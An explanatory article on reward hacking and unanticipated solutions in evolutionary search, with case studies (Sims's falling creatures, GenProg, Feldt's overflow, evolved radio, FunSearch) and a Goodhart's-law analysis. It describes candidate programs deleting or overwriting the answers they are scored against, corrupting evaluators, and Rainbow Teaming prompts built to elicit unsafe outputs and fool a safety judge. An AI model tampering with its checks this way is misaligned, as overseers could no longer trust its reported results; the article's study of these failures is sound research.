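# Unanticipated solutions in evolutionary search, and whether experimentation teaches designers to foresee them

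## What is evolutionary search, and what makes a solution unanticipated?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and builds the next population from copies and variations of the better ones. Engineers use it when they can judge a design more easily than they can derive one, and have applied it to robot gaits, electronic circuits, trading rules and antennas that went into space.

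The results often surprise the people who set up the search. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers in the field for firsthand accounts of such surprises, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 from across machine learning. In some of these stories the search produced a better design than anyone had expected, while in others it produced something that had an excellent score but was no use to the people who had asked for it.

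### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, mention a toy problem called Counting Ones, which is simple enough to work through by hand. Each candidate is a string of zeros and ones. The fitness function, which is the rule that gives each candidate its score, counts the ones. Suppose the strings have six digits and a random number generator has supplied these four:

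| Candidate | String | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 111001 | 4 |
| B | 110100 | 3 |
| C | 010010 | 2 |
| D | 000100 | 1 |

The algorithm selects A and B as parents because they score highest, and discards C and D. It then makes two children by recombination, cutting both parents after the third digit and swapping the tails, which gives 111100 and 110001. Finally, mutation gives any digit a small chance of flipping. Suppose the fifth digit of the first child flips, turning 111100 into 111110. The new population consists of A, B and the two children, with scores of 4, 3, 5 and 3. The average has risen from 2.5 to 3.75 and the best score from 4 to 5. The algorithm repeats the cycle with these four and will probably reach 111111 after a few more rounds.

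Real systems differ from this example mostly in scale and detail. Populations usually have tens or hundreds of candidates. Many algorithms also select parents at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to its score, so A would have a 40 percent chance on the first draw and D would have 10 percent. Giving weak candidates a chance helps keep the population diverse. A population that becomes uniform too early tends to get stuck on the first decent solution it finds.

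The candidates can be almost anything that a computer can copy, alter and score. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the obvious fitness function for a legged robot is the distance it walks before it falls. In AlphaEvolve, a recent system from Google DeepMind, the candidates are computer programs, and large language models rewrite them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a run in which a piece of code proposes the centres of some circles, and a fixed checker rejects malformed answers and computes the radius, which is the score. AlphaEvolve keeps rewriting the code to increase that score.

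### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by evolutionary search. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its loss is a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. For each weight $w$, the algorithm computes the slope of the loss $L$, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step downhill: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, if the loss is $(w-3)^2$ and the only weight starts at 5, the slope is 4. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight moves to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Vié and colleagues compare an evolutionary algorithm to a party of hikers spread over a landscape who share what they find; gradient descent is a single walker who always takes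 the steepest way. Because gradient descent needs a slope, its loss has to be differentiable, while the fitness function in evolutionary search does not.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which people can score an agent's performance but can't supply the right answer at each step. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward over time. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. Over many trials, actions that tended to precede high reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and gradient descent usually adjusts it.

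Fitness, reward and (negated) loss serve the same purpose in all three methods, and "objective" is the general word for them. Once the search is running, only the objective guides it. If the 1s in the toy example stood for faults in a machine, the same selection, recombination and mutation would produce faults just as efficiently. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", where the harness is the fixed program that tests and scores the candidates.

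The objective determines which candidates survive, but which candidates appear depends on how the designer encodes solutions, how mutation works, and what shape the network has. With AlphaEvolve, the user also describes the problem in ordinary language, and a language model given this description may well propose programs closer to what the user had in mind than random mutation would. Some of the designer's purpose can therefore enter through the proposals. But the description doesn't affect which programs survive, since a higher-scoring program that doesn't fit the description still displaces one that does.

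### Objective, proxy, intent and exploit

Designers usually rely on a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses an office-cleaning robot as his running example. No instrument measures whether an office is clean, so the fitness function gives the robot a point for each mess it cleans up. The robot can then earn points by making new messes and cleaning those up.

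The designer's intent is what he or she would accept as success after seeing the result in full. Before the first run, hardly anyone would think to specify that the robot must not make the messes it cleans up, yet anyone who watched it tip over a cup and mop up would object at once. Similarly, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that many details of a scientific experiment surface only once the experiment is under way. Part of the intent may therefore not be explicit when the designer has to write the objective.

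An exploit is a solution that scores highly on the objective but does not do what the designer intended. Finding and using exploits is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the second term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome.

There is also a formal definition, which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to the true reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

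$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy but lowers what it stands for. In an office with ten messes, a robot that earns one point per cleanup scores 10 for clearing them all. It scores 50 if it instead spills and wipes up the same coffee fifty times, even though the ten messes remain.

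A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, so the standard for a safe proxy is very high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls most practical reward functions hackable to some degree. But the definition only requires that such a pair exists. Whether a particular search ever reaches the exploit depends on how hard it is to find and how long the search runs.

### Three kinds of unanticipated solution

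An unanticipated solution is any high-scoring solution that the designer did not foresee, welcome or not. It helps to sort these solutions by what, if anything, was wrong with the set-up.

Sometimes the search worked correctly and returned a valid design that nobody had thought of. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of food but could not sense where it ended. The experimenters expected even the best of them to overshoot by a step, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

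In other cases the score was flawed. The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve limbs and gaits. Instead, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over.

In other cases, the score was reasonable and the flaw lay in the simulator or the test. Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, because errors in the simulated physics added up in their favour. The same thing happens with AlphaEvolve. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, candidate programs sometimes get a high score by returning a type of data that the evaluation function was not written to handle, even though the system cannot modify that function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" with leaky verifiers, such as those that used only a discrete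 approximation to check a global condition like whether a function is positive.

Neither boundary is sharp. The step-counter's fixed count is perfect for one trail but would presumably fail on a longer one, so a designer who wanted a general-purpose trail follower might call it an exploit. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. At the welcome end is Move 37, with which the Go program AlphaGo startled professional players in 2016. At the other end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, and it turned the red block over. They say they have no objective way to draw the line between the two ends. The classification depends on the designer's intent, which can differ between two designers who use the same fitness function.

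Dharna and colleagues call the line between a flawed score and a flawed simulator "necessarily fuzzy" because the two together make up the task. In one of their cases, agents in a StarCraft combat simulation learned to walk out of the area where they had control, and the game's own competent program then took over and won for them. The researchers changed the simulation so that the program no longer stepped in, so the case counts as a flaw of the environment. If the researchers had instead subtracted reward for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classified it under flawed rewards. The classification depends on the patch, the change a designer makes to rule out an exploit already seen. The distinction is still useful because someone who wants to prevent exploits needs to know whether to look at the scoring rule or the code around it.

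### Surprise and failure are separate matters

Calling a solution "unanticipated" describes what the designer knew, whereas calling it an "exploit" describes the result. The step-counter was unanticipated but, for its trail, was not an exploit. An exploit can also be anticipated. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a small simulated cleaning task in which the experimenters deliberately put a gap between the proxy and the true objective so that they could measure exactly how a remedy affected it. An agent that games that proxy has found an exploit that the experimenters anticipated.

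Whether a solution is unanticipated also depends on whose knowledge counts. An evolutionary algorithm that played the Atari game Q\*bert found two ways to score points without playing as intended. One relied on a bug that people already knew about. The other relied on a bug unknown even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version. Someone could have anticipated the first by asking around, but not the second.

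An algorithm can surprise the person who wrote every line of it. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result from computer science, that for many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. They also treat surprise as subjective to the experimenter, and warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was after it has happened. A falling tower looks like an obvious answer to "maximise average speed" once someone has pointed it out. Readers will therefore tend to think the designers careless, and the designers' own memory of what they expected is also imperfect evidence.

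This leaves the questions of why exploits are so common and whether experience lets people foresee them. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most frequent source of surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they did select for, though a collection of favourite anecdotes can't show how often this happens. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers have learned to expect loopholes in most reward functions. But a designer who expects a loophole may still not know where it is, and without knowing that can't close it before the first run.

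## What unexpected solutions has evolutionary search found?

In most of the well-documented cases, researchers found the loophole by watching a video of the evolved creature, reading the evolved program or attaching an oscilloscope to the evolved circuit, rather than from the score. Sometimes the only warning was a score that seemed too good for such a hard problem, but some results that seemed too good turned out to be correct.

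### Flawed scores

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking. He had scored them on average ground speed, hoping they would evolve limbs and gaits. According to Lehman and colleagues, each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that set the torque at its joints, and body and network evolved together. Each trial lasted ten simulated seconds, on land with gravity and friction. Tall, rigid creatures reached a high velocity by falling over at the start, without having to coordinate limbs, and some added a somersault that carried them further. Because a creature can fall only once, falling would have raised its average speed less in a longer trial. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature topple and settle before he began measuring its speed.

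Automated program repair has produced similar results. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that edits a faulty program and measures fitness by how many tests the edited program passes. The test writers expect a program that passes every test to work. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, the tests checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. Lehman and colleagues attribute such failures to tests written with human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to submit such a repair.

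In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several unremarkable generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and with nothing left to compare against, the test function gave every candidate in the population a perfect score. Elsewhere, researchers capped the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

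These tests left out something that a programmer would take for granted, and scores that specialists have used for years can do the same. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met every formal requirement and beat the best previously published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each layout with a standard criterion from geology. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert saw chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

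### Flawed simulators

In 1997 Robert Feldt set out to evolve software to control the equipment that stops aircraft on a carrier deck. The plane hooks a cable, and the system slows the plane by pressing on two drums attached to the cable. The software has to vary the pressure so that the plane stops quickly but safely. A simulator gave better scores to candidate programs that put less strain on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

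Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that it produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. When no bug turned up in the evolutionary algorithm, he began to suspect the simulator. It stored each number in a fixed amount of memory, and a force too large for that memory rolled over to zero, much as a car's mileage counter returns to zero after 999,999. Controllers that braked with enormous force therefore sometimes registered as applying none, which meant zero strain and a perfect score. On a real deck, the same controller would have been disastrous. Feldt later proposed using evolutionary search to find bugs in software, and his papers on the idea were early works in what is now called search-based software engineering.

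Nick Cheney and colleagues found a subtler flaw in their simulator when they evolved soft robots made of simulated cells. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The steps were then so large that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The physics engine pushed those cells back out, which gave the robots energy they had not supplied themselves, and they vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

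Evolution can also exploit weaknesses in the programs a candidate competes against. In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student entered a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm, and it won many games by opening with a move on an extremely distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. It isn't obvious that the move broke a rule, since the board was supposed to have no edge, but the course wasn't meant to teach this tactic.

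### Circuits evolved in physical hardware

A simulator contains only the physics someone programmed into it. If the search instead builds and tests every candidate as a real circuit, anything in the room that affects the output can become part of the solution.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a small corner of a chip whose internal connections software can change. An engineer would normally include a clock, or a resistor and capacitor to set a delay, but Thompson provided neither. After 5,000 generations the search had produced a circuit that did the task perfectly. Thompson had hoped for that, but he was surprised when he investigated how the circuit worked. When he disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, which should have made no difference, it performed worse. The circuit also depended on the temperature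 of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip.

The mechanism is still partly a guess. Lehman and colleagues attribute the effect of the unconnected parts to some form of electromagnetic coupling. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, say that the timing relied on a subtle analogue property of the chip, "possibly parasitic capacitance", which is the small, unplanned ability of ordinary wiring to store charge. The circuit showed that evolution can do without a clock, but a manufacturer who needed thousands of identical chips couldn't have used it.

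In their own experiment, published in 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Oscillators normally take their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slower oscillations require larger capacitors, which are difficult to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit that would run at exactly 25 kHz without capacitors. His apparatus, the "evolvable motherboard", was a grid of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement, and a computer could set up a new candidate circuit in less than a thousandth of a second.

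The fitness function had two parts. Write $a$ for the average strength of the output signal and $f$ for its average frequency. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr),$$

and for lower frequencies it was just $a$. The term in brackets is largest when the frequency equals the target. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and shrinks as the signal wavers. Layzell set the constant $k$ so that the target frequency corresponded to 3 volts on his measuring device. A steady signal at 25 kHz would therefore earn 3 on top of $a$, while one that averaged 25 kHz but swung between 20 and 30 kHz would earn 2.

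The computer took 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds, so it observed each circuit for 2 milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency. A signal that held steady for those 50 cycles and then drifted would score as well as a true oscillator.

Layzell also knew that the first term, $a$, would reward a circuit that produced only noise. He included it because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When he rewarded only the strength and frequency of oscillation in preliminary trials, the search had nothing to improve. Bird and Layzell had also anticipated one stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. They set the threshold at 60 Hz so that a circuit could not earn the frequency term by picking up the hum.

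Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator, within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, they saw a weak signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers rather than generating a signal, and the waves had been steady enough during the two-millisecond window to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. A radio receiver also needs an input that draws almost no current, and an open switch provided it. Bird and Layzell confirmed this by observing that in many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and fell again if that person was earthed.

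The successful oscillators were also unconventional. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, but they worked again, with the iron on or off, after the computer set them up again. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a connection to ground. Bird and Layzell write that it "proved difficult to clarify exactly how these circuits work". The tests confirmed that the oscillators met the specification on that motherboard, but nobody could say what other conditions would make them fail.

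### Valid surprises

Evolved designs can also puzzle engineers even when they are sound. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Jason Lohn, who worked on evolved designs at NASA's Ames Research Center, had seen algorithms produce designs that other inventors had already patented. Those patents are some evidence that the designs were useful, and they came from people with no stake in the experiment.

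Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) wanted a six-legged robot that could recover from damage in under two minutes. They evolved thousands of ways of walking in a simulator, so that a robot with a broken leg would have alternatives to try. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one cell for each combination of features the researchers have chosen, and each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination. Here the features were the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground, and the best candidate was the fastest.

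One cell was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground. The team assumed it would stay empty, but the search filled it. Lehman and colleagues report that in the video, the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second so that the robot's starting position wouldn't count against a gait, and this gave the robot time to turn over. Cully's team wanted variety, and a gait that doesn't need feet could be useful to a robot with damaged feet, though someone who wanted an upright robot would call it an exploit.

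Babak Hodjat's team had the opposite experience to Feldt's when they tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn which of several input signals to pass on. The search returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they ran the solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. When they read the code, they found that the solution needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the system evaluated them. Feldt and Hodjat both began with a result that looked too good. Hodjat's team could settle the question with an exhaustive test because the multiplexer problem had a limited number of inputs, but no such test exists for an aircraft controller.

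Dharna and colleagues cite 2006 work by Gregory Hornby and colleagues, whose evolutionary algorithm designed antennas good enough to go into space. A spacecraft antenna has to work outside the program that scored it, so a design could not have succeeded just by exploiting a flaw in that program.

### Evolution guided by language models

In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a large language model writes and alters the candidate programs, as in AlphaEvolve. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The language model wrote short programs that gave each point a priority. Another program used these priorities to build a set, and an automatic evaluator checked that the set was valid.

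Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team had not expected it to do so well. The language models of the time were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The researchers read one of the high-scoring programs and noticed that it gave the same priority to points that differed only by a certain rearrangement of their coordinates. They guessed that larger sets with this symmetry existed, restricted the search to symmetric sets, and obtained the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound for the problem. The pattern would have been harder to see in a list of points with the same score.

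Novikov also described programs that exploited the evaluator. Some altered the inputs it gave them. Others triggered errors in the scoring code by returning complex numbers where it expected ordinary ones, or lists whose entries were all the same. In tasks where the evaluator compared a program's output with a stored correct answer, FunSearch found this answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to produce.

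This is close to what happened when a GenProg candidate deleted the files that held the ideal output. GenProg had no language model, so such tampering does not require one. In both systems, the candidates were programs that ran on the same machine as the material used to check them. Novikov thinks that evolving executable code is particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving more restricted kinds of object. A language model may still make some exploits easier to find. He mentions programs that guessed the names of library functions, which random mutation would seldom get right.

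Rainbow Teaming (2024) used evolutionary search to look for weaknesses in language models. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues wanted a varied collection of prompts that would make a target model give unsafe answers, without relying on people to write each one. They used MAP-Elites to fill an archive with prompts. Each prompt's fitness was the probability, as judged by a separate model, that the target's response was unsafe.

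The search found prompts that worked on the target, as the researchers expected, but Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that it also found prompts that fooled the evaluator. Repeated mutation had produced text so unlike its training data that the evaluator labelled safe responses as unsafe. These prompts scored highly and survived, so the archive filled up with prompts that did nothing to the target. The researchers replaced the evaluator with one that compared responses instead of scoring each separately, which was harder to fool. Nobody can list all the odd texts that a neural network evaluator will misjudge, whereas a person can list the inputs on which the test of a sorting program goes wrong.

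### How the two collections were made

Most of these cases come from two collections of anecdotes. The organisers of the first sent a call for stories to the mailing lists of digital evolution researchers. They kept 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 people, and made the contributors co-authors. Lehman and colleagues call the paper a "greatest hits" collection in both the 2018 version and the one published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. They sorted the stories into flawed fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to biology.

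Most of the accounts are first-hand, which is the collection's main strength. Before it appeared, the stories had circulated by word of mouth, and nobody could be sure which details people had added. The account of Thompson's chip is not first-hand, because Thompson is not among the co-authors. They include his experiment as a comparison with Hodjat's.

In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published the second collection, which covers machine learning as a whole. It draws on the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of its 26 anecdotes are newly documented, and the other ten come from public sources such as interviews, blog posts and papers. The organisers advertised on social media and through their own networks, and wrote directly to people who had told them a good story before. They excluded most staged tests of whether a model will deceive or threaten someone, because they wanted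 behaviour that had turned up during other work.

In their call, the organisers asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They explained that such stories matter to the debate over existential risk, and gave a sample anecdote to show how surprising the stories should be. A researcher with a story about a harmless success had less reason to reply. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organise both collections, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

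### Selection and under-reporting

For a story to appear in these collections, a researcher had to notice something odd, remember it and submit it, and the organisers then had to choose it over others. Runs that went as expected were never candidates, and nobody has counted them, so the 32 anecdotes in the first collection could have come from a thousand runs or ten million. They show that evolutionary search can produce exploits in many kinds of problem, even when competent people run it, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

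The mix of stories in a collection is also a poor guide to how common each kind is. Exploits may outnumber valid surprises because they are more common, because they are funnier, or because contributors were asked for them.

Retelling can add further distortion. Dharna and colleagues include the evolved radio among their 26 anecdotes and describe how a receiver earned a nearly perfect score, but they don't mention the ten runs that produced the oscillator Layzell had asked for. A reader who knew only their version might conclude that the experiment had failed.

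There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues write that experienced researchers all know about such surprises, yet the surprises are absent from the academic literature. They give several reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising result was usually irrelevant to the question under study or interfered with studying it. Papers also conventionally describe only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often enforce this. A researcher who discovers that the simulated creatures are falling over will fix the simulation, run it again and publish only the second result.

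Researchers never share some surprising results with their colleagues because they don't recognise them as important. As a master's student, Antoine Frénoy studied digital organisms that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours. When he increased the penalty for secreting it, most populations stopped, but a few consistently continued. In their genomes, the genes for secretion overlapped with essential genes, so mutations could rarely remove the first without destroying the second. Frénoy had never heard of overlapping genes and thought the result was an uninteresting quirk of the software. He learned that they exist in nature only because he happened to present his results at a lab meeting.

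Papers and anecdotes include only the exploits that somebody noticed. Feldt looked for a bug because his scores were implausibly good, and researchers found the radio because someone thought to attach an oscilloscope. If an exploit had earned a respectable score and nobody had examined it, the researchers would presumably have reported a success. Lehman and colleagues advise their readers to look at evolved solutions regularly for this reason, and to read published results with some scepticism.

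So the collections overstate how common surprises are, the published papers understate it, and the sizes of both errors are unknown. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, though the results would still depend on what people notice and choose to report. A better measure would be a count from experiments in which someone inspects the outcome of every run. Bird and Layzell's paper nearly provides such a count. Ten of their 20 runs worked, so at most ten can have produced a radio, but they say only that "some" of the circuits were radios.

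## Why do high-scoring solutions so often miss what the designer meant?

An objective leaves out many requirements that people take for granted, so many solutions that the designer would reject can score well. The search keeps whichever solution scores best, or whichever it reaches first, and neither rule favours the solutions the designer had in mind.

This explains why exploits exist in almost any search. Predicting whether a particular search will find one is harder, because real searches try only a few of the possible candidates and reach some much more easily than others.

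### What an objective leaves out

Lehman writes that evolutionary computation has no procedure for writing a fitness function that covers all the background knowledge people bring to a task. He borrows the example of a robot that knocks over an expensive vase while crossing a room. He calls this a negative side effect rather than reward hacking, because the robot does reach its destination, but the cause is similar: the fitness function includes no penalty for breaking the vase. Lehman considers it often unrealistic, and at best tedious, for a designer to list everything the robot must not damage.

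Each condition that an objective omits can make a high-scoring solution less likely to be what the designer meant. Suppose the designer would accept a solution only if it met ten conditions, and the objective checks seven of them. If a random candidate has an even chance of meeting each condition independently, only one in eight of the candidates that pass the seven checks also meets the other three. If the objective omits one more condition, that falls to one in sixteen. Omitting a condition can add solutions to the set of high scorers but never removes any.

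The odds for a random candidate are often better than this, because many conditions hold by default. Hardly any lens system a person might sketch contains a lens 20 metres thick, like the one Gagné's search produced. But designers can easily forget such a condition, because every design they have seen already meets it.

Search can break a condition that random candidates usually meet. If the score doesn't penalise thickness and a slightly thicker lens scores slightly better, selection will favour thicker lenses in every generation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that if a proxy covers only some of the features the designer cares about, optimising it can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each further gain in the measured features is worth less to the designer and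 uses up more of what the unmeasured features need. The search still pursues these gains because the proxy doesn't include the loss in the unmeasured features.

### A worked example: the falling pole

The following calculation illustrates the case of Sims's creatures, which fell over instead of walking, but does not reproduce his simulation.

Take a uniform pole of height $L$ that pivots at its base. It starts at rest, tilted 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) from the vertical, and falls until it lies flat. Its score is the average horizontal speed of its centre of mass from release to landing. By conservation of energy, its rate of rotation $\omega$ at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical satisfies

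$$\omega^2 = \frac{3g}{L}\,(\cos 0.1 - \cos\theta),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Adding up the time the pole spends at each angle gives a fall time of about $4.95\sqrt{L/3g}$, or $0.91\sqrt{L}$ seconds when $L$ is in metres. A 10-metre pole therefore takes about 2.9 seconds to land. Its centre of mass starts 0.5 metres to one side of the pivot and ends 5 metres away, so it travels 4.5 metres and scores about 1.6 metres per second.

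The distance a falling pole covers grows in proportion to its height, but the time it takes to fall grows only with the square root of its height. A pole $L$ metres tall therefore scores about $0.49\sqrt{L}$ metres per second, so any pole taller than about 4 metres scores higher than a creature that walks at 1 metre per second.

| Height of pole | Time to land | Average speed until landing | Average speed over a fixed 10 seconds |
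|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 4 m | 1.8 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 2.9 s | 1.6 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 40 m | 5.8 s | 3.1 m/s | 1.8 m/s |

The designer wanted something that could keep moving, but the score didn't require it. A falling pole about 16 metres tall outscores a creature that walks at 2 metres per second. If height is unlimited, a tall enough pole can outscore any walker, however fast.

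The last column shows the results if the designer measures speed over a fixed ten seconds, including the time the pole spends lying on the ground. The 10-metre pole now scores lower than the 1-metre-per-second walker, but a pole taller than about 22 metres still wins. The exploit still works but needs a taller pole. A designer who tested the change only on poles of up to 20 metres would conclude that it had removed the exploit.

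Falling is also easy for a search to discover. Height is a single number, and every increase raises the score immediately. Walking requires several joints to move in the right order, and a creature with half a gait may score no better than one with none. A 1-metre pole scores 0.5 metres per second, so a creature that has just learned to shuffle at 0.2 metres per second would score lower and might leave no descendants.

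### Goodhart's law and the best of many candidates

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

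The regressional variant needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Suppose each candidate's proxy score $M$ is the sum of its true value $G$ and an error $E$:

$$M = G + E.$$

A candidate can score high because it is good or because it is lucky. The highest scorer is usually some of each, so selecting by score selects for luck as well as quality.

If the true value and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), it is possible to calculate the size of the effect. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution:

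$$\bigl(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\bigr)^4.$$

The largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.54 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.24. Multiplying by 1.41, the standard deviation of the scores, gives the expected score of the best candidate. The true value and the error have the same distribution and count equally toward the score, so each accounts for half of the best candidate's score on average.

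| Candidates tried | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | Expected true value of the best candidate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's true value keeps rising as the search tries more candidates, so choosing by the proxy is much better than choosing at random. But the gap between the winner's score and its true value also grows, from 1.1 with 10 candidates to 2.3 with 1,000. A designer who expects the design to be as good as its score will be more disappointed after a longer search, even though the design will be better.

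The highest-scoring candidate in the population is also unlikely to be the one that best does what the designer meant. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide, notes that for any two imperfectly correlated traits, whatever is best on one is rarely the best on the other, but will usually be well above average on it.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional effect, because an inexact measure always diverges from the goal at the extremes. But a designer can allow for it. Someone who knew that the errors in this example were as variable as the true values could correct for them by halving the winning score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, says this variant seems easiest to beat, for much the same reason.

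Regressional error alone can't explain the worst cases in the collections. It would produce a creature that walks a little worse than its score suggests, but Sims got one that didn't walk at all.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve but much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, where a single error can be larger than all the ordinary differences between candidates. Bugs in a simulator may well produce errors of this kind. For example, Feldt's braking controllers got perfect scores when the force overflowed the computer's memory.

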